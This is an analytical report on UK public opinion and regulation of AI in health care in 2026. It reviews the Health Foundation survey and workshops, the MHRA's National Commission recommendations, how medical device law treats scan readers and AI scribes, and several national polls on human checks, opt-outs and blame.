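# UK public attitudes to regulating AI in health care, September 2026

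## The Health Foundation report, the National Commission and the current rules

On 10 September 2026 the Health Foundation, a UK charity that researches health policy, published a report on what the public wants from the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission), an advisory body, published its recommendations for new rules the same day. Doctors in the National Health Service (NHS) already use AI to spot strokes and skin cancers early and to write up consultations. Current law regulates the tools that look for disease much more closely than those that take notes.

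Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) combined the Foundation's annual polling with a new series of public workshops in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*. They found that people largely support AI in health care, provided it is accurate and humans oversee it, and they drew five principles for regulators from the workshops. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the Commission. The Commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) cover devices, hospitals, staff and patients' right to information. The MHRA wrote in its press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), that the recommendations "respond directly" to the public's views.

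Some of what the public asked for, such as monitoring after a product goes on sale, is already a legal duty in some form, so judging whether the recommendations meet the public's requests also requires looking at current law.

### The Commission

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an NHS eye consultant and heads a UK research centre on the regulation of medical AI. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The MHRA's web page *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists ten other members, including a professor of machine learning, a lawyer who writes on AI and the professions, and the heads of two international groups that promote responsible AI in health.

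The Commission is "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament created it. It cannot make or change rules, only advise the MHRA and ministers, who decide. The *Summary minutes* of the first meeting of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, on 15 October 2025, set out a plan for monthly meetings until May 2026 and recommendations by the summer. The recommendations came in September, and on 6 October the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 of them. This was unsurprising, because the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, had promised in the MHRA's launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, to act on whatever the Commission recommended.

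The Commission was only partly independent of the MHRA, which calls it independent but hosted it and supplied its secretariat. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence* (2025), an open invitation to send in views, describes Denniston as chairing "on behalf of the MHRA". Companies including Google, Microsoft AI, Palantir, Medtronic and Philips belonged to the working groups that advised the commissioners, according to a membership list from the MHRA (2026).

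As well as finding out what patients want, the Commission was meant to help them benefit from safe and effective AI, support the government's ambition of making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and attract investment to the UK. It could therefore listen carefully to the public and still have reasons to decide against public opinion on some points.

### When software is a medical device

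Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease or injury. Neither the type of technology nor a doctor's use of it at work is enough to decide this. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on AI note-taking tools published in July, says the maker's intention is found in the label, the instructions for use and the advertising. A small-print disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis does not help a maker whose website implies that it is.

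The guidance gives the example of two tools that both summarise conversations between doctor and patient. One maker sells its tool as a way to cut paperwork, so it is not a medical device. The other tool is a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

A medical device then falls into one of four risk classes, from lowest to highest I, IIa, IIb and III. The class determines who checks the product before it goes on sale. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation (in Great Britain, an "approved body") must review things such as the clinical evidence, the maker's handling of risk and the instructions for use. For Class I, makers mostly declare for themselves that they meet the requirements and register the product with the MHRA.

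Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in Class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital functions where a change could mean immediate danger. The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" to include software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis without making the diagnosis itself. But active devices, which include software, fall into Class I, the lowest class, if no other rule applies. The Commission considered this a weakness. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade news report, the Commission found that many AI products are on the market as self-declared Class I devices, that this leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight before anyone uses them.

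In Northern Ireland, European Union (EU) device law applies instead, under the Windsor Framework, the UK's agreement with the EU on trade there after Brexit. A device needs a European CE certificate and mark, and the EU's classification rules differ from the British ones. Rewriting the 2002 Regulations would not by itself change the rules for patients there.

### A scan reader and a note-taker

A tool that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, for example, is a medical device because its maker intends it to help with diagnosis. It gives the doctor decisive information, so it belongs at least in Class IIa, and an approved body has to examine the evidence before the maker can sell it.

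Ambient voice technology, often called an AI scribe, listens to a consultation and turns it into text, increasingly with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The MHRA does not consider such a tool a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters, or suggest the standard clinical codes for conditions mentioned in the consultation, with a clinician reviewing the result. It becomes a device once it suggests its own diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without human approval. Makers can add such features in later updates, and the MHRA expects them to reassess with every change whether device law applies.

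Doctors' organisations did not like the ruling. The Royal College of Physicians pointed out in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that it departs from earlier NHS guidance, which had required suppliers to hold a Class I registration before joining the NHS's register of approved scribes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, on a testing programme, notes that at least one well-known scribe, TORTUS, had self-declared Class I status. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argued that the ruling puts patients at risk and leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

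Patients lost less protection at the approval stage than it may seem, because Class I was largely the maker's own declaration. The loss after sale is probably more serious. The maker of any medical device, including a Class I device, must monitor its performance and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but device law puts no such duty on the maker of a tool outside the definition. The MHRA warns in the guidance that hallucination (AI output that is fluent but false) is a known hazard in these products. If a summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor misses the gap, the next doctor to open the record may prescribe the wrong drug.

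Even so, the MHRA's reading of the 2002 Regulations looks sound. NHS England has its own guidance for hospitals and surgeries that adopt scribes, and data protection law also applies to them. The difficulty is that the definition depends on what a product is for, while a patient would more naturally ask what happens if it goes wrong.

### One approval for a product that changes

Approval before sale suits a product that does not change afterwards, such as a hip implant. It is often less suitable for AI software. The maker may update the model after approval, perhaps many times, and even an unchanged model can perform worse in a new hospital, where the scanners, patients and working practices differ from those in the original tests.

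Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who chaired the Commission's technology working group, said that generative AI, which produces text or images, can behave differently in different circumstances and can evolve after its first use, so regulators cannot rely on one approval. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in monitoring, but also sees more AI systems in use than most people do.

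Models need regular updating to stay accurate, but the Commission found that the current framework does not make this easy. The rules can therefore delay an update that would fix a product whose performance has declined, while allowing the product to stay on sale.

The law still applies after a device is sold. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow a written plan for post-market surveillance, which means checking a device's safety and performance once it is in use. They must investigate serious incidents and report them to the MHRA, look for rises in less serious ones, and correct faults. But the manufacturers do this checking themselves. If an AI tool that reads scans misses slightly more strokes each month, a hospital may not recognise any of the misses as an incident, because doctors miss strokes as well.

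### Polls, workshops and open consultations

The MHRA says the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. They took part in very different ways, and their responses are not all equally strong evidence.

In a poll, a large sample of people answer the same short questions, and the result can represent the country if the sample resembles the population. With a random sample of 8,000, about the size of the Foundation's annual survey, chance alone would seldom shift a percentage by much more than one point. But most people have never thought about how the state regulates medical software. They answer within seconds, and different wording might have changed their answers.

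In a deliberative workshop, people get information and time to consider it before giving their views. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the polling company ran the Foundation's workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026, with 78 participants who broadly reflected the wider population. They heard from experts, looked at real uses of AI and debated trade-offs. This format brings out people's reasons and what they prioritise when they cannot have everything, which polls do badly, but it cannot produce a national percentage. Even if the 78 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. The participants had also been briefed, and a different briefing might have led them to different views.

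Anyone could answer the Commission's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. People reply to open consultations because they have something at stake, such as a bad experience, a professional worry or a product to sell, so the percentages describe only those who replied. The responses are useful for detail and for identifying problems that pollsters would not have known to ask about.

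A finding is on firmest ground when it turns up in a representative poll and also survives several rounds of argument in a workshop.

### The Foundation as research partner

The Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner, and the foundation's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, was one of the commissioners. Representatives of the Commission helped to design the workshops and could observe the in-person ones. Commissioners heard about the preparations in February, a month before the workshops began (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, *Core Commission 5th Public Meeting Summary Minutes*, 2026). The Commission received the findings under embargo while it was still working on its recommendations.

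This was close to ideal for the research's influence, because the people who would write the recommendations helped shape the questions and read the answers in time to use them. Plenty of public engagement reaches policymakers after they have made up their minds, or answers questions they never had.

There is no sign that the arrangement led anyone to distort the results. An outside company ran the workshops, and the Foundation published the report under its own name, with its own account of what the findings mean for policy. If the arrangement had an effect, it was more likely on the choice of questions. The workshops covered the aims of regulation, the trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, speed and equity, what makes a regulatory approach feel trustworthy, and what safeguards people need to have confidence in AI. These topics all presuppose that the NHS will use AI, which is a reasonable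 assumption in 2026 but is also the Commission's.

Agreement between the two documents lends their conclusions less support than it would if the two bodies had worked separately, because the Commission had read the Foundation's findings. The Commission may have acted on those findings or may already have held the same views, and it is hard to tell which. The gaps are easier to interpret, because the Commission must have known where its recommendations fell short of what workshop participants asked for.

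## The annual survey of 8,000 people

The Health Foundation began its annual survey on technology in health care in 2023. The third round started in July 2025, about two months before the MHRA launched the Commission, so the Commission probably had little say in the questions. Thornton and colleagues drew on this polling for their September 2026 report, but the Foundation had already published the main results that March in *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026).

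The MHRA's April blog post about the Commission's work, *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), cited the Foundation's finding that the public puts safety and oversight above speed and economic opportunity. That finding comes largely from questions that made people choose between two statements. Such questions show which way people lean, but they are a poor measure of how strongly. An experiment in the same survey, on whether staff check the AI's decisions, supports a firmer conclusion.

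### Who answered

The polling company Censuswide ran the survey from 30 July to 1 October 2025. It questioned 8,000 members of the UK public aged 16 and over, and 2,027 NHS staff. The public sample matched census figures on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic group, and 85% of its members lived in England.

Nearly all of these people belonged to Censuswide's online panel, made up of volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys. Panels make it affordable to question 8,000 people. Matching the sample to the census corrects for shortages, such as too few pensioners or too few people in Wales, but not for traits that nobody measured. Someone who signs up to fill in online questionnaires is probably more at ease with computers than a neighbour of the same age, sex and occupation. In a survey about technology, this probably inflates support, by an amount that cannot be worked out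 from the survey.

The Foundation knew about this problem and had Censuswide interview by telephone 240 people at risk of digital exclusion, who might lack the equipment, money or skills to get online. To qualify, a person had to meet two of three conditions: being 65 or older, having a household income under £25,000, and having no qualifications from after the age of 18. This was sensible, but the 240 made up only 3% of the sample, so even if they were 30 points less favourable to AI than everyone else, including them would lower the overall figure by less than one point.

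A bigger sample would not have corrected any lean towards technology among the panel's volunteers. The Foundation reports only differences that are statistically significant at the 95% level, but significance tests account only for chance, not for this kind of bias.

Any lean towards technology in the panel distorts comparisons less than it distorts single percentages. If the lean is about the same each year, most of it cancels out when one year's figure is compared with the next. Most of it also cancels out when two halves of one sample get different versions of a question and their answers are compared. The survey is therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers support for AI than of exactly how many people support it.

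### What the public and NHS staff think of AI

The Health Foundation asked people whether AI will make the quality of care better or worse. It also asked whether they support using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and for administration, such as sending letters and planning staff rotas. The 2024 figures come from the Foundation's *AI in health care* (2024), which reported the survey's previous round of 7,201 members of the public and 1,292 staff.

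| | Public 2024 | Public 2025 | NHS staff 2024 | NHS staff 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve care | 33% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| AI will make care worse | 18% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| Support AI in patient care | 54% | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Support AI in administration | 61% | 66% | 81% | 86% |

Twice as many members of the public expected AI to improve care as expected it to do harm, but the largest share (43%) expected no difference or did not know. A third of the public opposed AI in patient care and about a quarter opposed it in administration.

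Support for AI in patient care is also less solid than the 54% figure suggests. Only 32% agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care, while 23% disagreed, so at least 22% of the public supported using AI on patients without agreeing that it is safe. Many people took no position on safety, and some may have assumed that someone, such as a regulator, would check it before the NHS bought anything. The public was almost evenly split on whether AI will make the right decisions about patient care, with 29% agreeing and 26% disagreeing.

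The share of people expecting better care rose from 33% to 38%, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about one and a half points between samples of this size. Support for AI in office work rose by five points, but support for AI in patient care, including diagnosis and treatment, did not change. Many of the tools people have become more comfortable with therefore fall outside device law.

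Opinion of the technology that the NHS already uses worsened, unlike opinion of AI. The share saying that technology makes care worse rose from 8% to 13% among the public and from 6% to 19% among staff, though majorities of both groups still said it makes care better. The Health Foundation points out that the questions asked people to judge what technology does now but what AI will do in the future.

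The survey is also more than a year old. In September 2026 YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern about AI in general, after a week of public warnings about its risks. This concern may not extend to a tool that reads X-rays, but it would be rash to assume that the small rise in optimism up to 2025 has continued.

The three rounds provide little evidence that people will soon get so used to AI that safeguards become unnecessary. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of the public who said they knew at least something about how the NHS uses technology rose from 50% to 55%, and the share who said the same about the use of health data rose from 34% to 39%. But the proportion happy to have robot-assisted surgery stayed at just over four in ten, and views on monitoring one's own health at home hardly changed. The Foundation's explanation is that knowledge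 responds quickly to new information, while preferences rest on values and change slowly. Three years is a short period for testing this, and people who say they know more may only have heard more about the subject.

### Why staff are more positive

The gap between staff and public support for AI is one of the largest in the survey. On patient care, it grew from 22 points in 2024 to 26 in 2025 because staff support rose and public support did not. The gap is wider on safety. Among staff, 61% agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care and 13% disagreed, a balance of 48 points in favour, compared with 9 points among the public. Half of staff agreed that AI systems are more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, and 26% disagreed. Among the public, 24% agreed and 36% disagreed.

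Members of the public chose "don't know" more often than staff did, which explains part of the gap in support. The Health Foundation attributes most of the gap to outright opposition but does not establish why the public is more opposed. Staff say they know more about how the NHS uses data, and they stand to gain if AI takes over their paperwork. They would also often be the people checking the AI's output, whereas patients usually cannot see whether anyone has checked it.

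Staff also had reservations. In 2024, 65% of them thought AI would make them feel more distant from patients, while 53% of the public expected to feel more distant from staff. Staff split almost evenly on whether AI would mostly improve health care jobs (44%) or mostly threaten them (43%). Doctors and dentists looked forward to using AI in their own work more than nurses, midwives and health care assistants did. Like the public respondents, the staff were panel volunteers, so their enthusiasm may be inflated too. Even allowing generously for that, a regulator who relied on clinicians to speak for patients would overestimate how ready patients are for AI.

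### The experiment on human checks

The Foundation asked members of the public whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI in each of six ways, some clinical and some not. It told half the sample that health care staff would check any decisions, and the other half that staff were not intended to check them. Comparing the two halves shows how much a check mattered to people without asking them directly.

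The Foundation reports the results as net support, the percentage who would be happy minus the percentage who would not. In 2025, 50% said they would be happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment if staff checked the decision, and 35% said they would not, so net support was 15 points. The other 15% took neither side. Net support is useful for comparing uses, but it doesn't show how many people are on each side. A result of 20% to 5% would also give 15 points, with 75% taking neither side.

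The 2024 round shows most clearly how support changes when staff don't check the AI's decision. Net support for AI choosing a treatment was again 15 points with a check, but fell by 55 points to minus 40 without one. If about 15% of people also took neither side on the unchecked version, a little over a fifth were happy with the idea and more than three-fifths were not. On that assumption, more than half of the people who would let a supervised AI choose their treatment would refuse an unsupervised one.

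For less risky uses the fall was smaller but still large. Net support for having AI write letters about appointments and test results fell from 39 points to 2. In almost every other case, more people objected to unchecked AI than accepted it. In 2025 the Health Foundation found that the fall had become slightly smaller but was still steepest for diagnosis and treatment.

This is the strongest evidence in the survey. The panel's probable lean towards technology affected both halves of the sample, so it cannot explain a gap of this size. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so they could not exaggerate the difference to look consistent or prudent. A smaller poll of randomly recruited people in December 2025 also found that support fell for every use of AI it covered when there was no human oversight.

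The result is easy to over-interpret because the Foundation did not tell people how accurate the AI was. Someone who hears that no one will check its decisions may reasonably expect more mistakes, so part of the 55 points could reflect a wish for accuracy rather than for a human as such. The result does not show how people would feel about an unsupervised tool proven to make fewer errors than a supervised one, a question a regulator may well have to answer. The wording may also have affected the result, since "not intended to be checked" sounds a little like negligence.

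The question also did not define a check. It could mean a radiologist reading the whole scan again, or a tired doctor clicking "accept" on the fortieth summary of the day. The public seems aware of the difference. In 2024 the Health Foundation asked people to choose the main disadvantages of AI in health care from a list of ten. They most often chose the risk that staff will not question the AI's decision even when it is wrong (30%), just ahead of the risk that its decisions will not be accurate enough (28%). Many people want a human check, but a good number of them doubt that it will work.

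In 2025, 35% of the public did not want AI to choose their treatment, even if staff checked the decision. A similar share, 33%, opposed AI in patient care when the Foundation asked the general question, which did not mention a check. Most people answering the general question probably had a supervised tool in mind. They had reason to in 2024, because the questionnaire described AI as something the NHS uses "to support staff with diagnosing and treating illness". It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 54% as support for AI that works alone.

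In 2024, 73% of respondents thought patients should be told if AI had helped decide on a medicine or course of treatment, and 54% wanted this even for an appointment letter. People aged 65 and over were more likely than younger adults to want to know about clinical uses of AI.

### Five forced choices

In its 2024 report, the Health Foundation acknowledged that asking about checking only in the abstract was a weakness of the experiment. Checking takes staff time, and a person who wants every AI output checked may feel differently if this means a longer wait. The Foundation called for research into which trade-offs people would accept. In 2025 it gave the public five pairs of statements and asked which in each pair was more important when using AI in health care.

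| First statement | Chose it | Second statement | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence proves that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations are in place | 71% | We encourage companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the AI tool's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain why AI tools produced their results | 50% |
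| People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | People always get health advice from a person | 55% |

Three majorities of 70% or more point the same way, but the format makes opinion look more clear-cut than it is. Respondents could not choose "both", although most people presumably want tools that work and want them soon. Someone who found the choice nearly impossible counts as much as someone who found it obvious, so a split of 70 to 30 could come from a public with strong views or from one with a mild preference.

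The statements also left out how much evidence would be required and how long the delay would be. A person might willingly wait a month for better proof that a tool works but object to waiting three years. To find out where the limit lies, the Foundation would have had to ask people to choose between specific options, such as an unchecked result today or a checked one in two weeks.

Some of the paired options hardly conflict. If AI sorts a queue of scans and a radiologist confirms each result, patients may get both a human check and a faster answer than they get now. Strict rules can help UK companies if hospitals trust the products that pass. The Health Foundation also asked what matters most when using AI in health care, and industrial growth is an odd answer to that, so even people who care a great deal about the British economy could have picked the rules. The Foundation calls the trade-offs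 "illustrative" and writes that in reality they "are not clear cut", since good regulation might deliver both speed and safety.

Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study* reported that 72% wanted strong evidence requirements even if this slows the rollout of new tools. The statement they chose did not mention a delay, but it is reasonable to infer that they would accept one, because the alternative was quick availability. Another poll suggests this inference is right. King's Health Partners (2026), a London partnership of hospitals and a university, reported that 76% wanted approval and regulation of health AI even if it took longer, while 17% took the opposite view.

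The direction of the three lopsided results is therefore credible. It fits the experiment on human checks, where people did not have to work out a trade-off, and another poll found the same direction with a differently worded question. The 70% figure is much less useful. It does not mean that 70% of the public would accept slower test results, and the MHRA cannot use it to decide whether a tool needs six months of evidence or two years.

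The even split between accuracy and explanation is harder to interpret. Half the public may care more about understanding a result than about its being right. Or many people, given two unfamiliar ideas and no "don't know" option, may have picked more or less at random, which would also produce a nearly even split. The 2026 workshops lend some support to the second explanation. Ipsos reported that participants, who had time to discuss the matter, made accuracy their highest priority.

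The last pair shows that the public's wish for human involvement has limits. While 70% put a human check ahead of fast results, only 55% put advice from a person ahead of fast advice. More people seem ready to give up talking to a professional than to give up having one check the result. People were also divided over the NHS App, which patients in England use to book appointments and see their records. About half (49%) would be happy to use it to get AI-generated advice on non-urgent problems, and 32% would not. This was the least popular of the 12 new functions the Foundation asked about, compared with 76% support for booking hospital appointments.

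### Differences by sex, age and social group

Women, young people and people in the lowest socioeconomic groups were less positive about technology and AI in all three years of the survey. In 2024, 28% of women expected AI to improve care, compared with 39% of men. On the corresponding question about technology in 2025, the figures were 51% for women and 59% for men.

People aged 16 to 24 were less likely than the public as a whole to think technology makes care better (48% against 55%). In 2024 they were also less likely than older people to expect AI to improve care. The Health Foundation does not yet have an explanation and plans more research. Young people may use AI more and have seen more of its mistakes, or they may use the NHS less and have less reason to hope for improvements, but the survey data are not enough to show which is right.

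The widest differences are between social groups. The Foundation grouped households by the main earner's occupation, using a standard British scale that runs from A (senior managers and professionals) to E (people in casual or the lowest-grade work and people who depend on state benefits). In group A, 68% said technology makes care better, compared with 40% in group E. Group E was also the only group in which more people expected AI to make care worse (28%) than to improve it (22%).

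Group E was also the only group for which the Foundation reported more opposition than support for AI advice in the NHS App, by 36% to 35%. The national rise in optimism between 2024 and 2025 came mainly from the better-off groups, A and B, while opinion in the other groups changed little.

The real gaps are probably larger than these. The people in group E who are most wary of technology are also among the least likely to join an online panel, and 240 telephone interviews could include only some of them. People on low incomes also tend to have worse health and can seldom pay for private care if they dislike how the NHS treats them. If a hospital replaces a receptionist or a nurse's phone call with an AI system, many of the patients who depend on that service will come from the group that trusts such systems least.

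Ahmed Binesmael, an analyst at the Foundation, told Digital Health that the NHS needs to involve the more sceptical groups in particular, so that new tools reduce inequalities instead of reinforcing them. This is good advice, but the survey gives the NHS little to act on. The Foundation can show that a woman in group E is likely to be more doubtful than a man in group A, but it cannot yet say whether she fears a wrong diagnosis, losing a person to talk to, or a system designed for other people.

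## Other national polls and a review of earlier studies

Nearly everyone in the annual survey had volunteered for an online panel, so the results could not show whether people less interested in technology think the same way. In December 2025, two months after that survey closed, the Health Foundation and Ipsos asked a probability sample, made up of people invited at random, about AI. In March 2026 the pollster Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), which covers chatbots, blame for mistakes and the right to refuse AI. The Foundation also reviewed 32 earlier studies of UK opinion.

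In these sources, as in the annual survey, most people want a human to check what AI produces. Estimates of how many people support AI in clinical care differ between the sources, probably in large part because the questions were different.

### The random sample of December 2025

Ipsos' UK KnowledgePanel has more than 25,000 members. Ipsos picks addresses at random and invites the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. According to Ipsos' *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP*, 2,214 people aged 16 and over answered between 4 and 10 December, a response rate of 51%. That rate excludes people who declined to join the panel. Even so, this method is better than the annual survey's for reaching people who are wary of technology. The Foundation developed the AI questions with the MHRA and the Commission's leaders.

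Awareness was low. More than a quarter of people said they did not know where the NHS uses AI, while others mentioned booking appointments, reading scans and chatbots. Graduates knew more than people with fewer qualifications. NHS England's *Surveying public perceptions of AI*, an older survey of 1,031 people in England, found that about 48% had heard nothing or very little about AI. NHS North East and North Cumbria reported much higher awareness, 84%, from a regional consultation, but people who take part in a consultation about AI are likely to have heard of it already. It is also easier to have heard of AI in health care than to know how the NHS uses it.

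People who do have an idea of how the NHS uses AI are often wrong. King's College London asked half its sample to guess what share of general practitioners (GPs) use AI in any part of their work, including paperwork, and the other half to guess what share use it for clinical decisions. The median guess was 43% for any use and 39% for clinical decisions. A 2025 survey of GPs put the real figures at 28% and 8%. The two guesses are close, so many people probably do not distinguish between the two kinds of use.

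Respondents to the December poll found AI most acceptable for administrative tasks and less acceptable the closer it came to clinical decisions. The least acceptable uses were triage and prioritisation, in which AI judges how urgent a case is and who should go first. As in the annual survey's experiment, removing human oversight lowered acceptance most for the riskier clinical uses.

People object more to AI sorting a queue than to AI reading a scan, perhaps because sorting mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. A patient whom AI wrongly places at the back of a queue may wait a long time before any clinician sees them, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool can look at the scan straight away.

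Ipsos also asked how safe AI would have to be. Many people said it must be at least as safe as the best health care professionals. A regulator that applied this standard literally would reject a tool that made fewer mistakes than most doctors but more than the best ones, even where the alternative was an average doctor or a long wait. A consistent minority said AI would never be safe enough. Better evidence is unlikely to persuade them, and a right to refuse AI might matter more to them than stricter approval.

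People gave the most weight to patient safety, accountability and explainability as aims of regulation, and less to innovation, speed and economic benefit. The high ranking of explainability is a little surprising, because van der Veer, Riste and Cheraghi-Sohi found that the public may put accuracy ahead of explainability in health care, though not in other fields. Respondents to the annual survey were evenly split when they had to choose between the two. These results are compatible if most people would like an explanation but many would give it up for a more accurate answer.

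### Why polls disagree about support for AI

Focaldata recruited the King's sample from online panels, as Censuswide did for the annual survey. Yet only 37% of the King's respondents supported using AI to help NHS staff with clinical decisions, and 38% opposed it. Strong opponents (15%) outnumbered strong supporters (8%).

Some other polls have produced similar figures, and others much higher ones. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported on a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 41% considered AI dangerous and wanted to keep it out of the public sector altogether. The previous spring, Ipsos' *Britons are open to the use of AI in the NHS* found people more comfortable than uncomfortable with a range of specific uses. J.L. Partners polled 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024 for the Royal College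 of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The highest figure comes from a separate study by biomedical engineers, described in King's College London's *Doctors stay, AI assists*.

| Source | What people were judging | In favour or comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London, March 2026 poll | AI helping with clinical decisions | 37% |
| Horton, on the Nesta poll | AI in the NHS | 38% |
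| Royal College of Radiologists | AI in health care generally | about 40% |
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | AI identifying people at higher risk of chronic illness | 48% |
| Health Foundation, annual survey 2025 | AI in patient care | 54% |
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | AI reminding patients to book follow-up appointments | 61% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | AI in radiology | about 80% |
| Healthcare Management's *Study examines public perceptions of AI in healthcare*, on the engineers' study | AI in medicine | 80% |

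The radiologists' poll gives the clearest evidence that wording matters. Support for AI in radiology was twice as high as comfort with AI in health care, and differences in sampling cannot explain the gap because the same people answered both questions. Respondents could take "AI in health care" to mean almost anything, including a machine that replaces the doctor, whereas radiology is a specific job in which a specialist is still involved. People can also support something that makes them uncomfortable. Only 13% thought radiologists should use no AI tools.

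The engineers' figure of 80% is probably less representative. In their study, 62% of people aged 50 and over considered AI safe, compared with 55% of younger people and 56% overall. If "younger" means everyone under 50, these figures imply that fewer than about three in ten participants were 50 or over, compared with nearly half of UK adults. The question was also very broad, so someone who wants AI used only for letters could still agree that medicine should use it.

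The gap between the King's figure of 37% and the Foundation's 54% is harder to explain. King's offered people the option of neither supporting nor opposing AI, and 23% took it, while only about 13% took neither side in the Foundation's survey. But that option would have reduced both support and opposition, and opposition was five points higher in the King's poll. The King's sample does not seem to have been more pessimistic about AI in general either. Of its respondents, 42% expected AI to improve the quality of care for people like them over the next ten years and 25% expected it to make care worse, a balance of 17 points, compared with 19 on a similar question in the Foundation's survey.

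The wording of the King's question may have mattered more. It referred to "clinical decisions", and support tends to fall as AI gets closer to the decision. Opinion may also have hardened between autumn 2025 and March 2026, though two polls with different questions cannot show that. The public seems to be somewhere between evenly split and moderately favourable on clinical AI. A minister who quotes one of these percentages should probably quote the question too.

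The polls are more consistent about which groups are doubtful. In the King's poll, 46% of women opposed clinical AI, compared with 30% of men, and 18-to-24-year-olds were the most opposed age group, at 49%. In the engineers' poll, women and younger people were also more cautious. The annual survey's finding that young adults are less positive is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to its panel.

### Approval, blame and the right to opt out

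King's College London asked people which of two statements was closer to their view. Most people (76%) chose the statement that AI tools for treating patients need to be "officially approved and regulated, even if this slows down their adoption". Another 17% chose the statement that doctors should be able to choose the tools themselves "without official approval, so they can be adopted quickly". The remaining 7% did not know.

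The 76% who chose the first statement knowingly accepted a delay, but the alternative was no official approval, which would be looser than the current rules for any tool that reads scans. Someone who finds the current rules too strict but still wants some kind of approval would have had to choose the first statement too. Respondents clearly rejected having no official approval, but this does not show that three-quarters of the public want stricter rules than they have now.

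Among NHS workers, 27% would let doctors choose without approval, compared with 16% of other respondents. Only 193 NHS workers took part, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it fits the Foundation's finding that staff trust AI more than patients do.

People agreed much less about whom to blame. King's described doctors using AI to help find problems in scans and X-rays, and asked people whom they would hold "most responsible" if one was missed.

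| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| The doctor or other professional using the AI | 34% |
| The NHS trust or hospital that introduced it | 24% |
| No single party, because responsibility would be shared | 20% |
| The regulators that approved it | 10% |
| The company that developed it | 6% |

Accountability was one of the public's main aims for regulation in the December poll, but these answers give a regulator little guidance on who should be accountable. The low figure for the company stands out because the company is usually the only one of these parties that can correct a fault in the model. The wording probably contributed to this low figure, since King's presented the AI as something a doctor uses, and people naturally blame a tool's user before its maker. If AI had read the scan alone, the doctor's share would presumably have been smaller.

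The public wants doctors to check the AI and is most likely to blame them when the check fails, yet doctors may have had no say in which product the hospital bought.

King's asked about opting out of four uses of AI: suggesting diagnoses from test results, flagging concerns in medical images, writing up appointments, and deciding a patient's place in the queue for treatment. People could say that patients should be "told in advance and given the option to opt out", that they should be told but have no opt-out, or that the NHS could decide without telling them. For each use, between 58% and 63% chose the opt-out, and only 16% to 19% thought patients did not need to be told.

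Support for an opt-out was almost the same for a note-taker as for a tool that suggests diagnoses, although in most other questions people were far more relaxed about administrative AI. Perhaps they see being asked as a matter of courtesy or control, which depends little on how dangerous the tool is. Some patients may also dislike having a note-taker record a private conversation, however accurate the notes are.

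The law gives patients less than this. The NHS does not have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians with a patient's own care, just as it does not have to offer one from digital X-rays. The National Data Opt-Out covers only the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. Patients should at least be able to find out when AI processes their data, but a notice on a hospital website can be enough. King's cites a Patients Association finding that only 10% of patients report being clearly informed.

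King's did not mention the drawbacks of an opt-out, which would vary a great deal between uses. A doctor whose patient refuses an AI note-taker can type the notes. A hospital that uses AI to sort its waiting list would need staff to assess everyone who refused separately, and those patients might wait longer. Some of the 58% to 63% who wanted an opt-out would probably change their minds if they knew this. The poll is better evidence that people want to be told, because telling them takes little effort and about three-quarters or more wanted it for each use, with or without an opt-out.

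### Whether better accuracy could replace a human check

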